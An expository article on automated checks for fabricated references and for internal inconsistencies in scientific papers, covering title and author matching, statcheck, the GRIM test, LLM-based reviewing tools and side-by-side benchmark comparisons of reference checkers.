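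A checker with access to the full publication history can accept the year of any documented version and reject the rest, so it does not need a general tolerance. For the article in the timeline, it would accept 2023, 2024 and 2025 but not 2022 or 2026. Mongeon and colleagues suggest that indexes could make this easier by recording all of an article's publication years instead of just one. OpenAI's announcement has only one publication date, so the checker would accept only 2025.

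## How are authors, titles and years compared with the published record?

Before a checker can compare a reference with the published record, it has to find the right record, and the details it searches by may be the ones that are wrong. A wrong DOI leads to another paper, and a wrong title may lead nowhere. For the re-audit of 50 survey papers, İlter therefore used a program that tries several routes in turn:

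1. If the reference has a DOI, the program looks it up. If the DOI exists, the program compares its registered title with the cited title. A similarity of at least 85% verifies the reference and ends the search. Below 50%, the program notes that the DOI belongs to a different work. If the DOI does not exist, it notes that instead. In both cases it moves on to the next step.
2. If the reference has an arXiv number, the program compares the cited title with the paper's latest title and with the title of its first version, since authors sometimes rename a paper. It keeps the higher score.
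3. If neither identifier has confirmed the reference, the program searches Crossref for the full citation and OpenAlex for the title, and keeps the best score.

A score of at least 85% in step 2 or 3 also confirms the work. The reference then counts as verified, or as a metadata error if step 1 found a fault in the DOI. If no score reaches 85%, the program uses the first row that applies in the following table.

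| Condition | Outcome |
|---|---|
| The DOI belongs to a different work | Identifier mismatch |
| The reference is to a web page, software or a dataset | Grey literature |
| The best title is at least 50% similar | Partial match |
| At least one lookup failed | Not checked |
| None of the above | Not found |

The last two outcomes separate a search that failed from one that found nothing. But because a partial match comes before a failed lookup in the table, a correct reference can be recorded as a partial match when the only index that holds its exact title is not responding.

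İlter searched again for the 326 references that were partial matches, identifier mismatches or not found, because none of these outcomes proves fabrication. A language model prepared a verdict on each reference, which İlter then reviewed.

### Comparing titles

The similarity of two titles depends on their edit distance, also known as the Levenshtein distance. This is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. *CheckIfExist* gives the usual formula:

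similarity = 1 − (edit distance ÷ length of the longer text)

A 60-character title can therefore have nine wrong characters and still reach 85%. This allows for typing errors, lost hyphens and differences between British and American spelling. But the titles of two different papers can also differ by only a few characters. Four substitutions turn "A survey of large language models for finance" into "A survey of large language models for science". Both titles have 45 characters, so they are 91% similar.

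For such cases, İlter added a rule that every word of five or more letters in the cited title, except common function words, must have a close counterpart in the record's title. "Finance" has none in the second title, so the match fails. To handle missing subtitles, the program compares the parts of a title before and after a colon separately. When it can extract the title from a citation, it doesn't compare the whole citation with a record, because the conference name in the citation could match the title of a proceedings volume.

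Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, instead compares whole words, dividing the number of words two titles share by the number of distinct words across both. The finance and science titles share seven of nine distinct words, or 78%, so this measure separates them more clearly than edit distance does.

Any threshold leaves some references just below it. Zhao and colleagues, who also used an 85% threshold, found generated titles that seemed familiar because they paraphrased real ones, but were not similar enough to match. In İlter's audit, eight of the 13 fabricated references were partial matches, a category that also included many real papers with slightly wrong titles.

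### Adding authors and years

A title check alone would pass the invented citation of Harlan and Voss (2021). The citation gives the exact title of the consistency paper by Fluri and colleagues, so the search in step 3 would find that paper with a score of 100%. Because İlter's first pass does not compare authors or years, the program would report the reference as verified.

Other checkers combine several details into one score out of 100. Naser gives the title 60% of the weight, the authors 20% and the year 20%. A score of 80 or more confirms a reference, 65 to 79 makes it probable, and anything lower counts as hallucinated. The tool tested in *Hallucination Detector* (Neralla, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the title 60%, the authors 25% and the venue 15%, and leaves out the year. It labels a reference as verified from 80, partial from 60 and likely hallucinated below that. When the title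 matches well but the authors do not, CheckIfExist takes the title score and subtracts half the difference between 100 and the author score.

Applied to Harlan and Voss, these rules give different results:

| Rule | As cited (2021) | With the year corrected to 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| İlter, first pass | 100, verified | 100, verified |
| Naser | 60, hallucinated | 80, confirmed |
| Neralla and colleagues | 75, partial | 75, partial |
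| CheckIfExist | 50, before further penalties | 50, before further penalties |

Under Naser's weights, correcting the year is enough to confirm a reference whose authors are both wrong. The score of 75 from the tool that Neralla and colleagues tested also includes 15 points for a venue that the citation does not give, because the tool uses the title score in place of any missing detail.

These weights give authors too little influence, at least for fabricated references that get published. Neralla and colleagues ran the tool on 100 fabricated references that GPTZero, which makes software for detecting AI-written text, had found in papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. The tool compared each reference with the closest real paper it could find. On average, the titles were 62% similar, but the authors were only 8% similar. The tool rated 66 references as likely hallucinated,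 28 as partial and six as verified. The titles of all six matched those of real papers almost exactly. In two of the six, the tool could not extract any authors, so it awarded the authorship points based on the title.

The year matched in 12 of the 100 references, differed in 70 and was missing from 18. The test contained no correct references, and their years also differ from the index quite often, so these counts can make the year look more useful than it is. Under Naser's weights, a reference with the right title and authors but the preprint's year scores 80, the minimum to pass, so giving the year more weight would cause it to be rejected.

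### One author, several spellings

Comparing authors is harder than comparing years because the same person can appear under several names. In *Dreaming Up Authors*, Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026) count two names as the same if the surname and first initial match, after adjusting for accents and name order. This correctly matches "J. Smith" with "John Smith", but it also matches "Jane Smith" with "John Smith". İlter compares only surnames, which are easier to extract, but this matches any two people named Smith.

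Accents cause errors when software removes them badly. A program that deletes every character outside the English alphabet turns "Tramèr" into "tramr", which does not match "tramer". The published record can contain similar errors. *Testing Our Foundations*, the study of references in computing education, found the author Chesñevar listed as "Ches nevar" in the ACM digital library's data.

Transliteration can change a name much more. The Russian mathematician Chebyshev also appears as Tchebychef, which is only 70% similar by edit distance. An author may also change their name, and some publishers then update earlier papers. A citation copied before the update was correct at the time but no longer matches the record. A list of known name variants can solve both problems, but similarity scores generally cannot.

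For missing co-authors, the result depends on the direction of the comparison. The tool that Neralla and colleagues tested calculates what share of the cited authors appear in the record. CheckIfExist calculates what share of the recorded authors appear in the citation. The paper by Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr shows the difference:

| Authors as cited | Share of cited authors in the record | Share of recorded authors in the citation |
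|---|---|---|
| Fluri et al. | 100% | 33% |
| Fluri, Paleka, Tramèr and Voss | 75% | 100% |

Missing authors don't affect the first measure, and added authors don't affect the second. CheckIfExist partly corrects for this by separately searching for names in the citation that are not in the record.

*Testing Our Foundations* found that most of the apparent author mismatches it covered were harmless. The researchers checked by hand 828 references whose titles matched a paper in the ACM's library but whose authors did not seem to. In 229 cases the error was in the ACM's data, which differed from the published PDF. Another 188 were acceptable variants, and 150 cited working-group and committee reports, which people cite in many ways. Only 225, or 27%, had real errors in the author list, and most of these left someone out. For example, one reference to a brain-imaging study by six authors omitted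 the second and third.

Missing author names are weak evidence of fabrication, much weaker than a list of entirely different people. Kim and colleagues included incomplete author lists among the error types in their benchmark, but could not trace any to a documented case of AI-generated citations.

### Chimeric references

Different tests can disagree about a chimeric reference because each of its details can look plausible on its own. This happened with two of the nine chimeric references in İlter's audit.

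The first example cites "ContrastiveMix: Overcoming Code-mixing Dilemmas in Multilingual Spoken Language Understanding" as a long paper by Lin, Chen and Liu at NAACL 2024, a conference on language technology. That conference did include a ContrastiveMix paper, but it is a short one by Do, Lee and Hwang about searching for information across languages.

The second is the reference to Self-Refine, whose real authors are Madaan and colleagues.

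| Test | ContrastiveMix | Self-Refine |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Looks right: correct form and publisher prefix | Passes: the real paper's arXiv number |
| Title | Fails: real name, wrong subject | Nearly passes: two words added |
| Authors | Fails: none of the three is right | Fails: invented list |

The real title is "Self-Refine: Iterative Refinement with Self-Feedback", which has 52 characters. Adding "with GPT-4" at the end takes 11 insertions, including the space before it, so the similarity is 1 − 11/63, or 83%, just below the threshold. Without those two words, the program would have verified the reference in step 2 and missed the invented authors.

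Comparing authors in the second pass found only two of the nine chimeras. For each of the 326 doubtful references, the program compared the surnames of the best match's first three authors with the cited authors. It marked 67 references as suspected chimeras because the titles were similar and the authors were not, but 65 of them were not chimeras. Of the seven chimeras it missed, five had titles so altered that the search did not find the real work, which left no authors to compare. The other two had authors who agreed with the record, so the program classified them as real papers cited under different titles. İlter identified these seven only by reading the entries.

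*Testing Our Foundations* found more references of this kind. Of the 30 fabricated references it identified, 13 matched no publication. The other 17 were hybrids, with a real title but a false author list, venue or year. All 17 included fabricated author names, and only seven included a correct author. One hybrid gave the correct title, conference and DOI of a paper on AI code generation but named three prominent researchers who had not written it. İlter's first pass would have verified that reference from its DOI.

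The figure of 17 out of 17 partly reflects how the researchers searched. When a reference matched a paper by title or DOI, they examined it further only if its authors seemed wrong. They would therefore probably have missed a hybrid with the right authors and a false venue.

Other evidence still suggests that language models get authors wrong more often than any other detail. For *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026), researchers asked several models without database access for references on 50 computer science topics, then checked each detail separately. Authors were the least accurate detail for every model. Zhao and colleagues describe a typical pattern in which a model lists plausible surnames from the right field, but the people named never wrote a paper together.

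### Using a language model to compare

A program with fixed weights cannot easily tell a harmless variant from a real error. In *CITECHECK*, Khajavi, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026) use a language model for this, but do not rely on its memory. Their system first searches arXiv, Crossref, Semantic Scholar (another large index) and OpenAlex for the closest real paper, and searches the web if these fail. The model then compares the reference with that paper and gives a score from 0 to 10. They instruct it to accept "et al." and small differences in punctuation, and to give 6 or 7 for a variation in an author's name or a year that is off by one or two.

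The researchers chose the cut-off points by trying different values on 190 references. A score of at least 7.25 means an exact match, 1.25 up to 7.25 means a minor hallucination, and anything lower means a major one. If an identifier leads to a real paper with a very different title, as when a fabricated reference carries a genuine arXiv number, the system calls a language model a second time to review the verdict.

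To test the system, the researchers started with 982 real physics references. They left 356 unchanged and used GPT-4o-mini to introduce small errors into 300 and turn the other 326 into references to nonexistent papers. The system chose the correct label out of three for 88.9% of the 792 references not used to set the cut-offs. The best language model used directly, with web search and 27 worked examples, was correct on 83.2%. The system's accuracy fell to 84.9% without the second review, and by six percentage points without web search.

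Invented papers were much easier to identify than small errors. The F1 score, which combines detection rate and precision, was 98 out of 100 for invented papers and 82 for small errors. But the invented papers may have been easier to identify than real chimeras. GPT-4o-mini was instructed to replace every key term in the title and include at least one made-up name, whereas the references to ContrastiveMix and Self-Refine keep the name of a real system.

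Some of the changed years counted as minor errors may not be wrong. In one example, GPT-4o-mini changed "Virey, 2009" to "Virey, J. 2008" and altered the web address. The arXiv number in the reference is 0804.0389, so the preprint is from April 2008 and the new year is correct for that version. The altered address is still an error, but the scoring instructions would give the reference a 6 or 7, which counts as a minor hallucination, even if only the year had changed.

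### Asking a model who wrote the paper

Before these systems existed, *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* (Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) tested a method that needs no database. The idea comes from detectives, who interview people separately and compare their answers to open questions. If a paper was in the model's training data, the model should name the same authors each time someone asks who wrote it, but its answers should vary if it invented the title.

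The researchers had each of six models produce 1,000 titles, five for each of 200 computer science topics. They counted a title as real if a web search for its exact wording found any results. Four experts checked 100 of GPT-4's titles by hand, and each agreed with the search on at least 99.

They then asked the same model, in three separate sessions, who had written each work. For "Communication Complexity and Applications: A Survey", one answer was Mark Braverman and three colleagues, while another was Ran Gelles, Ankur Moitra and Amit Sahai. The model estimated the overlap between each pair of answers from 0 to 100%, and the researchers used the average as the title's score. They had first tried using ordinary software to compare the names but found it inaccurate.

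By the web-search test, 46.8% of GPT-4's titles were fabricated. When a real title was paired at random with a fabricated one, the real one had the higher score about 88% of the time. Asking GPT-4 ten times whether the work existed did about as well, at 89% for the best wording. For ChatGPT and the largest of the three Llama 2 models, asking about authors worked better than asking about existence. Neither method was effective for GPT-3 or the two smaller Llama 2 models.

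Some fabricated titles got consistent answers because they resembled famous works. GPT-4 invented the title "Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making" and all three times named its authors as Hillier and Lieberman, who wrote a real textbook called *Introduction to Operations Research*. The opposite error also occurred, when a model produced a real title but could not name who wrote it. The researchers acknowledged that looking references up in an index would be more accurate.

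Later work by Zhong and colleagues suggests that the second error would be common. They gave three models from 2024 and 2025 the titles and years of 9,108 real papers and asked who wrote each one. They defined the error rate as the share of names, out of all those in the true list or the model's answer, that appeared in only one of the two. For papers with no more than two citations, the error rate was over 98% for every model. For the most cited papers, it was 36% for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 and 17% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

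The researchers gave the models no option to answer "I don't know" and did not measure whether repeated answers agreed. But the names a model guesses will probably vary, so the consistency method would flag many genuine papers that few people cite. Of the 1.92 million papers in the researchers' full collection, 37% had two citations or fewer.

GPT-4o did much better when it could choose from four author lists. Even for the least cited papers, it scored 79% after a correction for lucky guesses. But a checker could not copy this test directly, because one of the four lists was always correct. The author list in a reference may be wrong, and an invented paper has no correct list.

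Naser looked for agreement on the references themselves rather than on their authors. Ten models each answered the same requests for references three times. References that a model gave at least twice were real 88.9% of the time, and those that at least three models gave were real 95.6% of the time. Naser also trained a classifier to recognise fabricated references from their text alone. Given a real and a fabricated reference from a model not in its training data, it ranked them correctly about 83% of the time. Both approaches can help decide which references to look up first, but a correct reference to an obscure paper may well appear only once, from one model.

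## What can a paper's disagreement with itself reveal?

The easiest contradictions to find in a paper are broken references between its parts. A checker can compare the citations in the text with the entries in the bibliography and look for any that appear in only one place. Readers can't look up a source that is cited but not listed, and an entry that is never cited may be left over from an earlier draft. Most false alarms come from small differences in style, as when the text cites "Smith (2024)" and the bibliography lists "Smith (2024a)".

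References to tables, figures and sections can also reveal errors. If the text mentions Table 7 but the paper has only six tables, a table may be missing or a number may be wrong. Table 7 could also belong to an online supplement or to another paper under discussion, so the checker has to read the surrounding text.

Simple arithmetic can show whether a paper's percentages match its counts. Suppose a paper reports that 36% of its 12 participants answered "yes". Four out of 12 is 33% and five out of 12 is 42%, so no whole number of participants gives 36%. But if one person skipped the question, the paper is right, because four out of 11 is 36%.

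This check misses a wrong count if the percentage was calculated from it. *Evaluation of JATSdecoder as an automated text extraction tool for statistical results* describes an earlier survey as screening 39,717 articles and finding usable results in 16,695 of them, or 42%. The percentage agrees with the counts, but the survey covered 30,717 articles, so the true share was 54%. Someone seems to have miscopied one digit and then calculated the percentage from the wrong total.

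Comparing an abstract with the results is harder because the checker must decide whether two statements describe the same thing. An abstract might give an accuracy of 92% where the results table gives 88%. The figures contradict each other if they describe the same model on the same test, but the abstract may give the best of five runs and the table their average. A description can also disagree with the data behind it, as when İlter's audit misstated its study period.

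### Recalculating p-values

The best-studied check of this kind is statcheck, a free program for the statistical language R. It looks at significance tests, whose results usually consist of three numbers. The test statistic measures how far the data depart from what we would expect if there were no effect. The degrees of freedom depend mainly on the amount of data. The p-value is the probability of getting a test statistic at least that extreme if there were no effect, and psychologists usually call a result significant if it is below .05. The first two numbers determine the p-value, so a program can recalculate it.

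Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015), in *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, describe the procedure:

1. The program converts an article to plain text.
2. It searches for results in the exact format that the American Psychological Association (APA) prescribes, such as "t(37) = −4.93, p < .001".
3. It recalculates each p-value from the test statistic and the degrees of freedom. It assumes that the test was two-tailed, meaning that it counted effects in either direction.
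4. It compares the two p-values. A mismatch is an inconsistency, and it is a gross inconsistency if it also changes whether the result is significant.

For example, F(1, 23) = 4.5 has a p-value of about .045. A paper that reported it with p = .23 would contain a gross inconsistency.

Statcheck allows for rounding. For example, it accepts "p < .05" for a reported t(28) = 2.0. A value of exactly 2.0 gives p = .055, but the unrounded statistic could have been almost 2.05, which gives p = .0498. If the article contains the term "one-tailed", "one-sided" or "directional", statcheck also accepts a p-value that would be right for a one-tailed test.

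Nuijten and colleagues ran statcheck on the 30,717 articles from eight psychology journals, and it extracted 258,105 results from 16,695 of them. Of those 16,695 articles, 49.6% had at least one inconsistency and 12.9% had a gross one. Among individual p-values, 9.7% were inconsistent and 1.4% were grossly inconsistent. These shares are much lower because a typical article reported 11 results, and one inconsistent result was enough for the whole article to count as inconsistent.

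Gross inconsistencies were more common among results reported as significant (1.56%) than among those reported as nonsignificant (0.97%). Authors may round in their own favour or check welcome results less carefully. Journals could also be more likely to publish a paper whose mistake makes a result significant. The program cannot identify which of the three numbers is wrong. If an author types F(2, 56) = 1.203 instead of 12.03, a correct p-value will look like the error.

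### The dispute over statcheck

The program's developers measured its accuracy in *The validity of the tool “statcheck” in discovering statistical reporting inconsistencies* (2017). Its detection rate was 85.3% to 100% and its false positive rate was 0% to 4.0%, depending on the settings and on what they counted as an error.

However, statcheck can only check results that it can read. When Nuijten and colleagues compared it with an earlier hand count in 49 articles, it had read 67.5% of the results. Most of the others were in tables or had an extra number between the test statistic and the p-value. Böschen (2024), in *statcheck is flawed by design and no valid spell checker*, cites a reanalysis by another critic, Schmidt, that put the detection rate at only 52%. That figure is compatible with statcheck catching 85.3% to 100% of the errors in the results it reads, if Schmidt counted errors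 in unread results as misses. *Evaluation of JATSdecoder* reports that statcheck read 57.9% of the results in almost the same set of articles. If errors were equally common in the unread results, it would have caught between 49% and 58% of all errors.

Böschen tested statcheck on 187 short made-up results. It failed to read some because they used, for example, a semicolon instead of a comma or square brackets instead of round ones. It also misread unfamiliar statistics. Of 52 results that differed only in the letter naming the statistic, it misread 43 as chi-square tests, a common type with its own formula. These examples show which formats cause errors but not how often those formats occur in real papers.

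The more heated argument was about false alarms. In *Sources of false positives and false negatives in the STATCHECK algorithm* (2016), Schmidt objected that the program cannot handle corrected p-values. Researchers who run several tests on the same data are more likely to get a false finding, so they often raise their p-values to compensate. The Bonferroni method multiplies each p-value by the number of tests, so with five tests .01 becomes .05. Statcheck recalculates .01 and flags the reported .05, although the authors did nothing wrong.

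By then Chris Hartgerink, who co-wrote the survey, had launched a separate project that posted statcheck reports on PubPeer, a website for comments on published research. The board of the German Psychological Society complained that false positives in these reports could damage reputations, and advised researchers not to use the program in articles or public postings. Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues replied in *Response to Statement by the Executive Board of the German Psychological Society* (2016) that they had already compared statcheck with manual checks and published its shortcomings. They added that no diagnostic tool is perfectly accurate, and that writing privately to authors about errors had not led to any documented corrections. They knew of no bug that noticeably changed their estimates of how common errors are. Their 2017 study found that statistical corrections were more common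 in papers than they had first thought, but still did not explain the high error rates.

Both sides were partly right. In the 49 hand-checked articles, statcheck flagged 56 of the 775 results it read, and 11 of those flags were false alarms caused by corrections for multiple testing. Those 11 are 1.4% of the results, too few to change a survey's conclusions much. But they are 20% of the flags, so about one in five public comments based on the flags would have been wrong.

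Another 11 flags were for results reported as "p = .000". A p-value cannot be exactly zero, so statcheck counts this as an error. The researchers who did the hand count had accepted it, presumably as a rounded figure.

### Averages that cannot exist

The GRIM test, short for granularity-related inconsistency of means, checks whether a reported average of whole numbers is possible. Suppose 20 people each rate something with a whole number from 1 to 5, and the paper reports an average of 3.47. A total of 69 gives an average of 3.45, and a total of 70 gives 3.50. No total gives 3.47, so the reported average is impossible.

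In general, if N people give whole-number answers and the paper reports the mean M to two decimal places, there must be a whole-number total that satisfies

N(M − 0.005) ≤ total < N(M + 0.005).

In the example, the total would have to be at least 69.3 and less than 69.5.

The result changes if each person's score is an average of three ratings. The 20 people then supply 60 whole numbers, and if these total 208, the mean is 208/60, which rounds to 3.47. A checker that assumed one rating per person would have wrongly flagged this figure.

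According to *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026), a critic of experiments on whether men can smell women's sexual arousal applied the GRIM test as if each participant had given a single whole-number rating, and several averages looked impossible. The experimenters replied that each score combined two or three ratings, such as pleasantness and sexiness. Some of the averages were possible once the test used the right number of ratings.

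The test also catches fewer mistakes as samples grow. An average of 20 whole numbers can have only 20 two-decimal endings (.00, .05, .10 and so on) out of a possible 100. If a mistake produced a random ending, the test would catch it 80% of the time. With 60 whole numbers it would catch 40%, and with 100 or more it would catch nothing, because every two-decimal ending is then possible.

A mean can also fail the test because of how it was rounded. One trial with 40 cancer patients in each group reported mean self-esteem scores of 5.67 and 5.77. Totals of 227 and 231 would give exactly 5.675 and 5.775, which normally round up to 5.68 and 5.78. The reported means therefore fail the test, but they would be possible if the authors had cut off the third decimal instead of rounding. The journal later retracted the article after other concerns about its data and p-values. The 2026 commentary recommends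 stating the assumptions with each flag, for example that a mean is inconsistent "if the variable was integer-scored and N is correct".

### What language models add

Statcheck and GRIM each look for one kind of mistake, while language models can look for many kinds at once, including errors of reasoning that no formula can check for. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) tested this with SPOT, a set of 83 papers containing 91 errors that the papers' authors had acknowledged. OpenAI's o3 did best of the ten models in the main test, with a detection rate of 21.1% and a precision of 6.1%, which means that roughly 19 of its more than 300 flags matched known errors.

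Precision was low partly because the scoring counted every flag outside the list of known errors as false. Son and colleagues thought such flags were very unlikely to be correct, based on case studies in two fields. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), people instead judged each of 316 flags that a language-model checker had raised in 60 published AI papers. *SciCoQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026) describes that checker as relatively precise but weak at finding all of a paper's errors.

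Newer models find more errors. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) reports that a single request to Gemini 3.1 Pro found over half of 29 errors from SPOT. The jump from 21.1% exaggerates the progress, because all 29 errors were in equations or proofs, which o3 was already relatively good at finding. Given four attempts, o3 had found 62.6% of the equation and proof errors in the full set and none of the duplicated figures.

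Real errors are scarce, so other researchers plant their own. Xi, Rao and Payan (2025), in *FLAWS*, used language models to insert errors that undermine a paper's main claims, producing 713 paper-error pairs. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, planted errors in papers from eight fields and tested several reviewing programs. OpenAIReview performed best. It reads a paper one passage at a time and keeps a running summary of its definitions, equations and claims, so it can compare a symbol on page 20 with its definition on page 3.

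With GPT-5.5 as its language model, OpenAIReview found 71.6% of the errors, compared with 59.8% when the researchers simply gave GPT-5.5 the whole paper:

| Type of error | Example | GPT-5.5 alone | With OpenAIReview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental | Cause and effect reversed | 67.0% | 85.2% |
| Claim | False statement about a result | 67.0% | 83.3% |
| Reasoning | Circular argument | 60.0% | 70.0% |
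| Surface | Flipped sign or changed number | 45.8% | 47.3% |

Both methods missed more than half of the surface errors, even though these look simplest. The running summary hardly helped, probably because these errors sit within a single equation. Some may also not have been real errors. When the researchers examined 40 planted errors by hand, they judged seven invalid or ambiguous, mostly changed numbers and altered claims about data.

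Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. GPT-5.5 again did best, finding 71, while Claude Opus 4.8 found 52. Litvak ran these two models, the newest in any of the tests, in June 2026. All the systems together found 93. The seven they missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted something a reader would need. In one paper, Litvak removed the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions. Such a deletion doesn't create a contradiction in the text, so a checker has to know what should have been there.

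Neither study measured a false positive rate. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on Litvak's ten papers to find its 71 errors, and nobody checked whether the other comments were right. Nguyen and colleagues have some evidence on false positives from a public version of OpenAIReview that used an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. Users liked 407 comments and disliked 283, and a language model that sorted the dislikes attributed 109 to false alarms. But users voted on only 2.5% of the comments, so the votes don't show how many comments were wrong overall.

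### Comparing a paper with its code

A paper and its code are especially hard to compare because the code may be spread over many files and describe the same step very differently. Baumgärtner and Gurevych collected 92 real discrepancies from complaints on the code-sharing site GitHub and from attempts to reproduce published work. They gave 22 language models the papers and code. The two best, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, each found 46.7% of the discrepancies. The models had particular trouble when the code contained an important step that the paper left out.

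PaperDoctor, the program that misjudged the date of the GPT-4.5 reference, includes a check of this kind. It works in three stages:

1. It screens the writing, figures and references, and extracts every claim that it could verify.
2. It sends each claim to a specialised check. One compares claims with the code, one works through the mathematics, one searches earlier literature, and one examines the design of the experiments.
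3. It reruns selected experiments, starting with those that matter most to the paper's conclusions, once the author has approved the cost.

Each finding must include the evidence for it and a suggested correction, so an author can look up the sentence or line of code in question.

In one example from Lin and colleagues, a paper describes replaying eight stored training examples every 10 steps, but the code's default replay frequency is 1. This may not be an error. A default applies only if nobody chooses another value, and the authors may have chosen 10 when they ran the program. A record of the run would show which value they used. Baumgärtner and Gurevych exclude such mismatches from their collection if the code lets users select the paper's setting.

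In another example, an AI-written paper on catalysts states that it used SciBERT, a language model for scientific text, to turn each material into a list of 768 numbers. But three files in its code name a different model, which produces 384 numbers, and the code never loads SciBERT. This example is more convincing because a forgotten default is a less likely explanation, although the released code could be a different version from the one used for the paper.

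PaperDoctor's third stage can also go wrong. A microscopy paper claimed that a training method called soft focal loss had almost doubled the detection rate of its best models. Lin and colleagues reject this because two models trained with the method had rates of 0.43 and 0.49, a ratio of 1.14. The program seems to have compared these two models with each other, but testing the claim requires the rates of models trained without soft focal loss, which Lin and colleagues do not give.

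In an evaluation of PaperDoctor, graduate students judged its findings on 30 of their own unfinished papers. They accepted 70.6% of 1,299 findings as real issues, though the rate ranged from 23.5% to 97.0% between papers. The evaluation excluded the code check because the code for unfinished papers was often incomplete, so that check's accuracy remains unknown. The program's confidence was a poor guide to which findings students would accept, since they rejected 25% of those it labelled as errors but only 18% of those it labelled as warnings.

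### Arithmetic and interpretation

Statcheck and GRIM use arithmetic that is reliable as long as the numbers are right. Their false alarms come from assumptions about what those numbers mean, such as whether the authors corrected a p-value or averaged several ratings. These assumptions are few enough for a programmer to list in advance, and a reviewer can often settle a flag by looking up one fact. Judging an abstract, an argument or a piece of code requires interpretation throughout, and a model can misread the text in ways that nobody has listed.

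Language models also give different results from one run to the next. When Son and colleagues ran each model eight times, it rarely found the same errors again. On average, o3 found 18.4% of the errors in one attempt and 37.8% in four. Statcheck gives the same result every time, so running it again finds nothing new, but another researcher can reproduce each of its flags.

Arithmetic does not guarantee high precision, though:

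| Checker | Flags | Share judged correct | How the flags were judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statcheck, 49 articles | 56 | At most 61%, or 80% if "p = .000" is an error | Comparison with a hand count |
| o3 on SPOT | Over 300 | 6.1% | Comparison with a list of known errors |
| PaperDoctor, 30 drafts | 1,299 | 70.6% | Opinion of the papers' authors |

We can't use these percentages to rank the checkers, because the judges applied such different standards. False positive rates would be a fairer comparison, but only statcheck has one. It checks individual p-values, so researchers can count the correct ones it doesn't flag. A reviewing program comments on a whole paper, which has no obvious number of correct items.

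The two approaches could be combined, with ordinary software still doing the calculation. Böschen suggests that language models could help extract statistics from the many formats that statcheck cannot read. A model could also look for any sentence that mentions a correction or explains how a score was calculated, and quote it for the reviewer.

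## How accurate are the checkers when tested side by side?

Reference checkers are easier to compare than programs that review whole papers, because a bibliography has a fixed number of entries and people can determine which are correct before the test. The test can then measure false positives as well as detections.

### Five tools and 104 references

The test of CheckIfExist on 104 references was part of a comparison of five tools, which Badalova and Mayr published in July 2026. The references came from three documents, and the 33 problematic ones included references with wrong titles, authors or DOIs, and works that the researchers could not verify at all. The rates for all five tools are:

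| Tool | Problematic references flagged | Correct references flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 of 33 (97%) | 36 of 71 (51%) | 47% |
| CheckIfExist | 31 of 33 (94%) | 34 of 71 (48%) | 48% |
| Hallucinator | 29 of 33 (88%) | 28 of 71 (39%) | 51% |
| HalRef | 24 of 33 (73%) | 53 of 71 (75%) | 31% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 of 33 (55%) | 20 of 71 (28%) | 47% |

RefChecker missed only one problematic reference, but it flagged half of the correct ones. HalluCiteChecker raised the fewest false alarms but missed almost half of the problematic references. Both had a precision of 47%, but RefChecker would give a reviewer 68 flags to check, while HalluCiteChecker would give 38.

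HalRef's precision was no better than that of picking references at random, and it flagged correct references slightly more often than problematic ones. The input may partly explain this, since HalRef expects either a bibliography file or a PDF in the format of ACL, a language technology conference. Badalova and Mayr list errors in extracting references from PDFs among the tools' common problems.

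One of the three documents supplied 65 of the references and 26 of the 33 problematic ones, so the results depend heavily on that document. Even if the 33 had been a random sample, RefChecker's true detection rate could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%, and HalluCiteChecker's from about 38% to 70%. RefChecker and CheckIfExist differ by only one detection and two false alarms, too little to rank them. The high false positive rates are less likely to be due to chance, because every tool flagged at least 28% of the correct references.

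### Thirteen checkers on HALLMARK

HALLMARK, Kim and colleagues' benchmark, is much larger. It contains 2,526 references in BibTeX, a common file format for bibliographies. Of these, 1,036 are correct and 1,490 are faulty. Nearly all the correct ones come from DBLP and describe papers from five leading AI conferences between 2021 and 2023. The age of these papers makes the test easier, since many models wrongly reject more recent ones.

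The researchers made faulty references by using software to change details of real ones, asking a language model to invent new ones, and writing some by hand to defeat particular checks. They also collected 108 that had appeared in real papers. They sorted the faulty references into 14 types, and into three levels of difficulty based on how much work a human would need to do to check them. A DOI that does not exist is easy because one lookup exposes it. Authors taken from a different paper are of medium difficulty because the checker has to find the real paper and compare. The title "Attention Is All You Want" is hard because it differs by only one word from the title of a famous paper, "Attention Is All You Need".

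The main comparison used 606 faulty and 513 correct references. Twelve language models judged each one from memory, without searching. The thirteenth checker was a simple program that only tests whether the DOI exists. Ten of the results are:

| Checker | Date of run | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOI test only | 5 May 2026 | 21.8% | 4.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 May 2026 | 47.6% | 5.0% |
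| Llama 4 Maverick | 5 May 2026 | 61.4% | 14.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2 September 2026 | 90.6% | 15.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 September 2026 | 91.6% | 16.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 May 2026 | 76.7% | 22.8% |
| Mistral Large | 5 May 2026 | 71.6% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 5 May 2026 | 83.7% | 41.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 5 May 2026 | 86.0% | 53.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5 May 2026 | 91.1% | 70.2% |

Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2 caught almost the same share of faulty references, but DeepSeek-V3.2 flagged more than four times as many correct ones. The small gap between the two Claude models was not statistically significant.

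Kim and colleagues also tested their own program, bibtex-updater, which looks up references in databases and checks them using fixed rules. It had a detection rate of 82.0% and a false positive rate of 5.1%. They left it out of the ranking because they had developed it alongside the error types, which could give it an advantage.

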